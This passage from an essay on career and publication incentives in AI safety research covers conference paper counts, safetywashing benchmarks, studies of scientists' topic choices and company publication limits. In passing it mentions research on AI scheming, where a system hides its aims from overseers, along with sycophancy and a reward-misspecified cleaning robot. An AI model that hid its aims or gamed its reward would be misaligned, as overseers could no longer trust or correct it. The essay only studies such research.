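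The similarity suggests that conference reviewing is not the only possible cause of the pattern, but it doesn't rule out reviewing as a cause. Company researchers write for conferences too, and Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the conference safety papers. Companies may also keep some research secret, especially if attackers could use it to learn which safeguards to get past.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

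For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They did this to find out how far AI safety had grown apart from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. The twelve were the three main conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, five venues for research on language processing, and three smaller conferences on ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning.

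To find the relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword and remove those that were mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

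In the version of their paper published in 2026, Roytburg and Miller show that the combined yearly total of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. It fell to 1,275 in 2025 only because the data for that year don't include NeurIPS and ICML.

Roytburg and Miller don't break the papers down by topic, and their labels are too broad to separate out catastrophic risk. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "self-replication", but also "jailbreaking" and "validation". The data are also a poor guide to differences between venues. The language model kept 98% of the ICLR papers that had matched a keyword, but only 53% of those from NeurIPS. The two conferences are so similar that the gap probably reflects a problem in the data.

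Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who writes papers with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Going from co-author to co-author, they could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher in five steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

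The divide between safety and ethics researchers is real but less stark than it sounds. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so part of the distance between the fields exists because ethics researchers have few links even to each other. About half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record of safety and ethics work. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors, whatever they work on.

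### Where the conferences put safety

Conferences tend to group safety with ethics. NeurIPS has asked authors to choose subject areas so that the program chairs can find suitable reviewers. Its 2019 list had no entry for AI safety. In 2020 it added one under a new heading, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", alongside fairness and privacy.

Safety has not become its own heading since then. ICML's 2026 call for papers lists it as one of seven examples of "trustworthy machine learning". For 2027, ICLR lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". The corresponding area on the form authors filled in for ICLR 2026 included "alignment". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* mentions neither safety nor alignment. Its closest topic is "Socio-technical aspects of AI", though the list is not meant to be complete.

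A paper on AI deception could therefore go to a reviewer who knows a lot about fairness or privacy but little about deception. The lists don't show how often this happens, because conferences also match papers with reviewers in other ways. Even without a heading, safety grew to 8.3% of accepted papers.

### Workshops, position papers and forums

The conferences steer some exploratory research to workshops. ICML tells workshop organizers that their topics should "lean more towards exploring new ideas, open problems, and interdisciplinary areas" than the main conference does. ICML (2026) chose workshops on technical AI governance and on philosophy and machine learning, among others. But some workshops seek work that is as easy to assess as papers in the main program. For example, one on failures of AI agents asks for "Reproducible Triggers, Trace Diagnostics, and Verified Fixes".

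Tutorials can lean further towards engineering. After asking the community for nominations, ICML this year accepted tutorial proposals only on set topics. One topic combined safety with machine unlearning (making a model forget something), watermarking and fingerprinting.

ICML requires ordinary papers to have "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", but researchers with a purely conceptual argument can submit a position paper, which argues for a point of view. The NeurIPS track for position papers also accepts "arguments from reasoning", including methods from other disciplines. ICML has a similar track, where a paper this year from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen argues that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. Another, by Ball and Hackemann, argues that the alignment community is unintentionally building tools for censors (MCML, 2026).

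The best comparison between forums and preprints is four years old. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment preprints from arXiv. They used software to group these into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and looked at who wrote most in each cluster before naming it. Research on the foundations of alignment, on human values and on governance appeared mostly on the forum. Research on aligning agents and on aligning tools such as language models appeared mostly on arXiv.

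This matches the prediction, but conference reviewers can't have kept the theory off arXiv, since they don't review preprints. Theorists may have skipped arXiv because they did not plan to submit to a conference, or because the readers they wanted were on the forum. A few people's habits also mattered a great deal. The foundations cluster had 988 articles, and its three most prolific authors wrote 154, 95 and 94.

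Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that they had missed many recent preprints, because the number of arXiv papers they found dropped sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing. They trained a program to recognize alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. With the additional papers, the arXiv count grew as fast as the forum, and the clusters stayed much the same.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

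Some of the legible work that counts as safety may do little to make AI safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks just because they are better at everything. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to best capture how the models differed. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

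| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 0.33 |
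| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. A company could improve its scores on all four by training a larger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". On sycophancy, however, more capable models tended to do worse.

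A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. The Brier score, for example, measures whether a model is as confident as it should be. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 across language models, but it can still help someone compare two ways of correcting a single model's overconfidence. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The models in the study are also long out of date, and newer ones might rank differently.

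Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. Roytburg and Miller mention the criticism but don't test how many papers it applies to. It could apply to many, because alignment training is the second-largest safety topic at the main conferences and researchers often judge such training by whether people prefer the results. If so, even researchers who stayed in safety research could have shifted toward making models more useful.

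### Other explanations for the pattern

The large share of legible topics could come from newcomers. The team that counted the conference papers also drew up a list of safety organizations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the team could check had one. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The 2019 numbers are tiny, and the team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but most of the growth clearly came from outside the established safety organizations.

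Newcomers can change a field's averages without changing what established researchers work on. Suppose established researchers publish 50 papers, 20 of them conceptual. A few years later they publish 100, 40 of them conceptual, and newcomers publish another 900, 18 of them conceptual. The conceptual share has fallen from 40% to about 6%, although no established researcher has changed topic and the number of conceptual papers has almost tripled.

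A researcher may also publish different work in different places. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, Paul Christiano had 29 articles in the human values cluster, which was mostly on the forum, and 13 in the tool cluster, which was mostly on arXiv. Someone who looked only at conference papers could conclude that such a researcher had given up theory.

The mix of topics may also reflect what researchers think is most useful. Evan Hubinger, for example, came to prefer experiments because there were finally capable models to experiment on. It is also hard to attribute shifts between legible topics to a preference for legibility. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the main conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Robustness papers are at least as easy to judge as interpretability papers, so researchers must have had some other reason to prefer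 interpretability, such as its promise, novelty or funding.

### Following the same researchers

Counts of accepted papers don't show whether conceptual papers are scarce because reviewers reject them or because few are submitted. ICLR's records could show this, because its rejected submissions are public. If conceptual papers made up 3% of safety submissions but 1% of acceptances, reviewers would be rejecting them more often than other safety papers, possibly because they were worse. If they made up 1% of both, the shortage would begin before review.

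A study of whether researchers change topic would have to follow individuals. It could start with everyone who wrote conceptual research on catastrophic risk in, say, 2022, wherever it appeared, and collect everything they wrote over the next five years. It would have to include forum posts and workshop papers, because otherwise a researcher who took up a legible topic while continuing conceptual work might appear to have dropped it. The study would also have to track people who stopped publishing. It could build on the conference count, whose data are public and whose team has suggested adding arXiv preprints and forum posts.

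Such a study could also test whether rejection changes what people work on. Miserocchi and colleagues compared the jobs of accepted and rejected ICLR authors. A similar comparison of topics could show whether researchers switch to legible topics more often after a conceptual paper is rejected than after one is accepted. Rejection might make anyone try something new, so the study would need to make the same comparison for experimental papers.

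The main obstacle is that there are few conceptual papers. The conferences accepted 27 papers on agent foundations over eight years. If reviewers accepted a quarter of submissions, there were roughly 108, perhaps 36 of them at ICLR. ICLR would then have rejected 27 and accepted 9, and with so few papers, even a large difference could easily be chance, such as half of the rejected authors changing topic compared with a quarter of the accepted ones. More data may come from ICML, which this year began to let rejected authors make their submissions and reviews public. But those who agree may be the ones who still believe in their paper, and they are probably the least likely to change topic.

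## Evidence from other sciences that rewards change research topics

AI safety has too few conceptual papers to show whether career rewards change what its researchers work on. Economists and sociologists have studied the question in other sciences, mostly biomedicine, where they can follow thousands of people. They have fairly good evidence that evaluators and citation counts favor conventional research. Their evidence that individual scientists choose different topics as a result is weaker, and the changes they found were mostly modest.

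*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) begins with the case of Mario Capecchi. In 1980 Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, which aimed to develop a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, and by 1984 he had strong evidence that it could work. When he applied to renew the grant, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007.

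Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed. His reviewers favored the safer projects, but he did not follow their advice. Researchers need larger samples to learn how many scientists in his position would have followed it.

### What evaluators and readers reward

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*). Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise.

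The result for novel proposals supports the claim that rewards favor conventional work, but random assignment cannot show that the novel proposals were as good as the others, so some may have deserved their low scores. The result for expertise is more secure, because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. It also casts some doubt on the idea that safety papers get lower scores at conferences because outsiders review them. A safety specialist may notice more weaknesses in a safety paper than an outsider would, and score it lower.

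However, in the study of Austrian grant proposals that Liu and colleagues cite, human evaluators tended to select the more novel ones. Carson and co-authors asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, whereas funding agencies do not. Unusual proposals may therefore be at a disadvantage partly because agencies average reviewers' scores, and not only because scientists dislike them.

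Novel papers tend to receive their citations late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, analyzed 1,056,936 papers from 2001 in all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of very different journals. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. For the first three years, the most novel 1% in each field were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, but from the fourth year on they were more likely. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become more likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited.

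Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being in the top 1% by citations over 14 years. That is still only a chance of roughly 1.4% instead of 1%.

The delay matters most for tenure. If a professor publishes an unusual paper three years before her review, the committee will probably decide before its citation advantage appears. The committee will also consult experts in her own field, and Wang and colleagues found that the extra citations to novel papers came mainly from other fields. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. Leading journals may have rejected these papers, or researchers may not have submitted them there.

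Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, asked whether risky questions earn enough citations to be worth the risk. They recorded which chemicals appeared together in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. Between 1983 and 2008, 86% of the pairings repeated earlier ones, 12% were new pairings of known chemicals, and 2% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even though untried pairings grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Many of the untried pairings were surely not worth studying, but scientists did not explore more as their opportunities grew.

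Papers that only repeated known pairings received 8.4 citations on average, compared with 11.0 for papers with a new pairing and 12.9 for papers with a new chemical. Risky questions therefore look better if one counts only projects that led to a paper. If 80% of conventional projects lead to a paper, a project on a new pairing has to succeed at least 61% of the time to earn as many citations per attempt, and one on a new chemical at least 52%. Foster and colleagues had no data on failed projects, but they thought the real success rates were lower, which would make the conventional project the better choice for someone who needs citations.

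If Foster and colleagues are right, scientists already take more risks than citations alone would justify. The researchers think the hope of a major discovery explains this. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did. The study is evidence that ordinary rewards favor conventional work, but also that some scientists don't simply follow those rewards.

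### How scientists respond

Azoulay and colleagues studied a kind of funding that makes gambles like Capecchi's safer. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organization, typically appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. They can change direction freely, and if HHMI doesn't renew them, they get two more years of funding while they look for other support. They publish 29 papers on average in their first five years, but HHMI asks for only the five most notable at renewal. By contrast, a standard NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and scientists with few results struggle to renew it.

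About 16% of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second. But recent achievements had a clear effect on the decision only at the second review, so scientists had time to try something that might fail.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mostly on NIH grants. They excluded scientists with no good match in the other group, weighted the rest to make the groups similar before the appointments, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the 1% most cited. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their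 appointment. This increase is hard to explain by HHMI merely picking rising stars, because rising stars should not fail more often.

Scientists' topics changed less than their results did. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointments. The overlap was about 10% lower for HHMI scientists than for the prize winners, and the HHMI scientists' keywords were more recent. This supports the claim that rewards shift researchers' topics, though the typical scientist did not take up an entirely new subject.

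HHMI's panel may have picked scientists who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI also gave them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. A generous budget might let someone add a new line of research even under a short grant. The study can't separate the effect of longer funding from that of greater freedom or better feedback, because HHMI provided all three together.

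Tenure also gives researchers more freedom, and it comes at a known date. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Their publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure and then leveled off or fell, whether they were 6 or 14 years past their doctorates. Similar researchers in Europe, in government laboratories and in university jobs without tenure did not show this pattern, so professors evidently work toward the tenure decision.

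After tenure, the professors' papers combined earlier research in more unusual ways, and fewer reached the top 5% by citations. About two thirds took up at least one new topic within five years, and about a third dropped at least one. Almost all the professors continued with at least one old topic.

The rise in novelty is roughly what one would expect if people choose safe questions to get tenure and return to riskier ones afterwards. But the rise was gradual, without the sharp break at tenure that appears in the publication counts. Some professors may instead have run out of good ideas on their old topics. This explanation fits the finding that, after tenure, professors' papers on new topics were more likely to become highly cited than their papers on old ones. Tripodi and colleagues describe the link between tenure and novelty as a correlation.

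The most convincing evidence that a reward caused scientists to change topic comes from NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

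In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) also used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to attract scientists to a new subject. He looked at who applied, how much money was on offer, and how similar the subject was to each scientist's earlier papers. Similarity affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile.

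Even small changes of topic were expensive. Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closely related next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a more typical one. By Myers's estimate, she would want about four times as much expected NIH funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. To change her research by 30%, she would want about $4 million, far more than NIH's common grants provide.

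Myers suggests why it costs so much to get scientists to change topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, scientists have spent years acquiring specialized knowledge, and many care about what they study. The estimates may be too high for other topics, because NIH staff told Myers that they often use these competitions to fill gaps in their research portfolio, and scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those subjects.

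Myers's results are evidence that established researchers don't readily change topics for money. But they also suggest that an early choice of topic can last. If a student picks a subject because it will help her get a job, she may later find it as hard to leave as the virologist does.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The finding that evaluators and readers are slow to reward unfamiliar work probably applies to AI safety. How much researchers change their topics in response to rewards is much less certain. The effect is probably larger among safety students than among established biologists, and smaller among people who entered AI safety because they fear a catastrophe.

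None of these studies measured conceptual research, which is different from novel research. Wang and colleagues would probably count a paper on loss of control as novel if it cited philosophy journals alongside machine learning ones. They might also count an experiment that borrows a technique from neuroscience, even if a conference reviewer could judge that experiment quickly. The studies therefore don't show that evaluators penalize papers for having no experiments.

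Safety researchers can change topics more easily than biologists. A student can often use the same code and rented computers to study deceptive models or malicious prompts. She also has less expertise and reputation to leave behind than a professor with a laboratory. Career rewards therefore probably influence her choice of topic more than NIH money influenced the scientists Myers studied, though she can probably change back more easily too.

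A researcher who plans to return to a catastrophic-risk question after tenure may wait a long time. The professors that Tripodi and colleagues studied commonly got tenure 6 to 14 years after their doctorates. With a five-year doctorate, that is 11 to 19 years after starting graduate school. Even then, most would add the question to their existing work instead of switching to it entirely. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years can't rely on this plan.

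### Faster publication and company salaries

Faster publication should make risky experiments less damaging to a researcher's career. Others can cite a preprint within weeks, so a novel paper may not need four years to catch up in citations. If an experiment fails, the researcher can start another and still make a main conference within the year. But frequent deadlines also give her more occasions to compare herself with colleagues who have finished something. In this respect, the deadlines resemble the short grants that Azoulay and colleagues contrasted with HHMI's longer ones.

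Conceptual research gains less from quick publication. The maze experiments came three years after the argument about learned goals that they partly illustrated, and experiments on deception had to wait for more capable models. Publishing faster could not have shortened those delays much, so quick publication probably increases the advantage of experiments over arguments about future systems.

High company salaries probably give researchers more reason to do legible work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that accepted conference papers raise the chance of getting a job at a large technology company. The $4 million in Myers's estimate is research funding, which a scientist can't take home, so a salary several times a doctoral stipend may persuade more researchers to change topics.

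But a well-paid alternative can also make risky research safer for the researcher, much as HHMI's two years of extra funding do. A student who can program well may risk her doctorate on a difficult question because she could still find a good job if the project failed, though that job might not let her keep working on the question.

### Safety funders and motivated researchers

Funders who care about catastrophic risk weaken the effect, because researchers can earn money and respect for work that conferences undervalue. But their grants are often much shorter than HHMI's. Even with an extension, a MATS fellow gets at most about 15 months, whereas the HHMI scientists began to outperform the prize winners only four to five years after their appointment. A safety funder that wants results within a year may therefore draw people into safety research while still steering them toward questions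 they can answer quickly.

Myers's results also suggest that funders will mostly attract people whose work is already close to what they want, as happened in mechanistic interpretability. If it were as expensive to get safety researchers to change topics as biomedical scientists, the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has spent since January 2024 would pay for only about 50 people to change their topic by 30%, but MATS alone has taken in 631 people. Safety researchers must either cost much less to persuade or have already wanted to work on safety.

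Many AI safety researchers clearly wanted to move into the field. Alex Turner was prepared to risk his doctorate to switch to safety, and he didn't need the offer of a $4 million grant. People like him are probably less willing than the average scientist to give up what they care about for a paper or a job. Foster and colleagues' findings on prizewinners suggest that ambition can have a similar effect in other sciences.

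Strong motivation doesn't always lead researchers to slow or unusual work. A researcher who thinks only five years remain to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to choose a six-month experiment, whether or not it helps her career.

Even a motivated researcher can't stay in the field if nobody will pay her, and these studies provide little evidence about researchers who had to leave. Tripodi and colleagues included only professors who got tenure, and Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists who had all won a major appointment or prize. Both samples therefore exclude anyone who chose a risky topic early and left science because of it.

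## Whether safety research fares better under other incentives

Safety researchers who leave academia to escape its incentives will face different ones elsewhere. AI companies pay for research that protects or improves their products. Non-profits have to keep their donors, and people who post on safety forums want the respect of other users. Academic incentives could distort researchers' choice of topics and still be better than any of these.

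### The case for mainstream standards

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that safety researchers should adopt the working habits of machine learning, an approach they called pragmatic AI safety. They agreed that the conferences and citations machine learning researchers relied on were flawed, but noted that these researchers had still taught computers to color images, predict how proteins fold and play poker better than any human. In their view, no other community had a better record of solving technical problems in AI.

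They credited several habits for this. Researchers break a distant goal into small, simplified problems they can test. Many people can work on these problems at once and measure progress objectively. The field spreads its effort over many directions, authors have to convince anonymous reviewers, and reputations depend on a long record of results.

Benchmarks and published code also let a field grow. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that older safety research, which used mathematics and theory to study future systems, had made little progress and could not absorb many newcomers. A professor can give a new student a benchmark and expect a useful result within months, but it is much harder to give her a problem that nobody has defined yet. Published code and data let a second team check a result and build on it, whereas someone building on an informal argument may first have to work out what it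 assumes.

Anonymous reviewers matter because they are strangers, who are less likely to share the author's assumptions. If ten people read an argument independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice. But if all ten learned the subject from the same essays and share the assumption behind the flaw, they may be little better than one reader.

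Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to show by measurement that a safety method does not also make AI systems more capable in general. Otherwise, recruiting thousands of people to safety could speed up the technology they were supposed to make safe. Conference reviewers do not require this and would normally welcome a method that improves both safety and general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Woodside were not defending conference incentives as they stood. They also wanted more attention to social pressures, regulation and safety culture. They meant these proposals to complement existing safety research.

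The record they cite is strongest for problems with a clear test. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but nobody can yet check predictions about superhuman systems this way. Mainstream habits have therefore worked well on the kind of question that conferences already favor, but there is much less evidence that they work for conceptual research.

Hendrycks himself found mainstream standards easy to meet, though few students can gain their independence as quickly as he did. Early on, he spent a week on general AI research to secure the freedom to choose his own topics. During that week he created GELU, a mathematical function used inside neural networks, and then moved to safety.

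### How much academics already contribute

In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics unintentionally contribute to preventing an AI catastrophe. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. One review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism.

To find the relevant share of academic work, Leech combined four quantities:

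relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that aims to make present systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capability research that also helps with present safety, and *SL* is the fraction of present safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

If, for illustration, *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that such work was 80% less effective than research aimed directly at advanced AI, partly because academics face pressure to publish quickly and conform. That leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers, about as many as in the safety community at the time. Leech's own estimates had a very wide range but led to a similar conclusion, that academia contributed at least as much as the safety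 community, to within an order of magnitude.

The answer depends heavily on the discount. One reader thought that not knowing about catastrophic risk might make research on a relevant topic only 10% less useful, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. Another guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the valuable work, which implies a discount of 92% in this example.

| Discount on academic work | Equivalent in dedicated researchers |
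|---|---|
| 10% | 527 |
| 80% (Leech) | 117 |
| 92% | 47 |
| 98% | 12 |

The reader who proposed 70% thought that alignment needed focused attention and that people with other goals would rarely help with its core problems. Leech had listed nine useful contributions from academia over two decades, but considered two from the dedicated community in 2019 alone more significant. One was Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimization. Leech replied that the nine were only examples that had come up by chance. A proper survey, which nobody had done, might have found many more.

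Counting researchers also ignores any harm their work does. A third reader expected most mainstream research to help capabilities at least as much as safety, and dedicated safety research to help mostly safety. An academic whose robustness method makes AI systems easier to sell may have contributed to safety in Leech's sense without making the world safer.

A surplus of research on one problem also can't always make up for neglect of another. Debate and other methods of overseeing advanced AI can substitute for each other, so it may not matter if researchers neglect one of them. But if a safe system has to be both robust and aligned, thousands of papers on robustness will not make up for a lack of work on alignment. This objection applies most directly to career incentives. If academic rewards leave conceptual research undone and the solution requires it, a large total contribution will not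 fill that gap.

A reader who was putting AI systems into hospitals thought the estimate had left out companies, which had strong commercial reasons to make their products robust. They found it perverse that the safety community had moved from theory toward similar work just as academics and companies were taking up that work. They also thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions revealed very little about how the systems worked, because its main purpose was to make users trust the systems.

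Leech expected academics with ordinary motives, such as gaining prestige and following leading researchers, to soon produce more safety research than the dedicated safety community. The growth in conference papers from outside the established safety organizations supports this prediction. It is uncertain how much those papers reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Leech's discount is just as uncertain.

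### What an insular field loses

Safety researchers save time by keeping to their own institutions. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Hiring acquaintances makes sense for each hire, but it tends to bring in people who think alike, because many of the field's researchers and funders already live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and work or socialize together.

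A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it, to the study of ape language 50 years ago. Scientists then read too much into what their animals did, and the group fears the same mistake in scheming research. Someone who already worries about rogue AI may interpret ambiguous behavior as a plot. Most papers reporting such behavior come from a small, close community of overlapping authors, so they may not provide independent confirmation.

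Insularity could also make it harder for the field to persuade outsiders. Other scientists earn a good deal of public trust through peer review, credentials and long training, and a field that does without these has to earn it another way. This matters if researchers find a serious danger and need a government to act on it.

One could go further and argue that the focus on catastrophic risk is itself the distortion. If a closed community has greatly overestimated the chance of extinction, its funders and forums are steering researchers toward imaginary problems. Conferences would then be correcting this by moving researchers from deceptive superintelligence to real problems such as malicious prompts. Critics of scheming research want more careful evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they do not make this argument.

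Whether the stronger view is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which no study of incentives can settle. But people can also be biased against warnings about AI. In an open letter to staff at AI companies, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls "motivated reasoning". A conference reviewer from outside the safety community may also not be neutral about its claims if they have spent a career building AI systems.

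### Publishing from inside an AI company

Company researchers do not depend on conferences for their salaries, but they need permission to publish. That requirement did not always constrain them much. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was fairly well insulated from its commercial side, and that people could still do research with no commercial use. He thought this was probably harder now. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about publishing around 2022, when both began to turn their research into products.

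The former employee who described OpenAI's clearance process to Transformer said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

A company's refusal to let an employee publish a paper harms the researcher more than a conference rejection does. A rejected author can post the paper as a preprint and submit it elsewhere, but an employee who is refused clearance may have nothing to show for the project. Even a modest chance of refusal is therefore a reason to choose another topic, and outsiders have no record of the projects that were never started.

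In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), Miles Brundage writes that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had spent more than six years at the company, where he led policy research and later advised it on its readiness for advanced AI. He had helped write several versions of its publication policy and still thought some limits were reasonable. He also thought the case for leaving was stronger for policy research than for work on safety and security, so his experience may apply less to technical researchers.

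Another researcher's departure led to similar complaints about economic research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that anonymous sources suggested to WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on AI's economic downsides. OpenAI replied that it studies disruptions as well as benefits.

Google DeepMind restricts publication partly for competitive reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

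Some researchers seem to have left DeepMind because of its new limits on publication. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The head of the firm that compiled these figures noted that the decline coincided with the new limits. It also coincided with very large pay offers from rivals and a shift of DeepMind staff toward its Gemini models, so the limits may have been a small part of the cause. The figures cover all kinds of AI research, not just safety.

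Companies can have good reasons for keeping safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety technique may also make AI systems more capable, so publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes employees do not want to spend time writing a paper. But when a company publishes nothing on a topic, outsiders cannot tell whether it did the research.

### Commercial demand and standing inside the company

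Customers create demand for some alignment research. Ben Garfinkel gave the example of a company trying to build a house-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for removing dust may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so the company has to find a better way of telling it what people want.

This kind of demand ends once the product works. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer, which protects the company's reputation today. But debate between AI systems was too undeveloped to help any product when Delaney and colleagues examined the companies' incentives in 2024.

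Working at an AI company may change researchers' beliefs as well as their topics. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading AI companies. If so, the field's view of how hard alignment is, and how well it is going, depends heavily on what is comfortable to believe inside those companies. The participant offered this as an impression and did not measure anyone's views.

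Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said people there were nearly resigned to the race to build advanced AI and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that many former colleagues are terrified by the risks but fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

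These researchers seem to have been willing to admit that they were afraid, despite any worry about their standing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Staff there could speak openly about extinction and keep their jobs, at least for the moment. It is harder to tell from outside whether a researcher whose findings delay a new model is as likely to be promoted as one who helps to release it.

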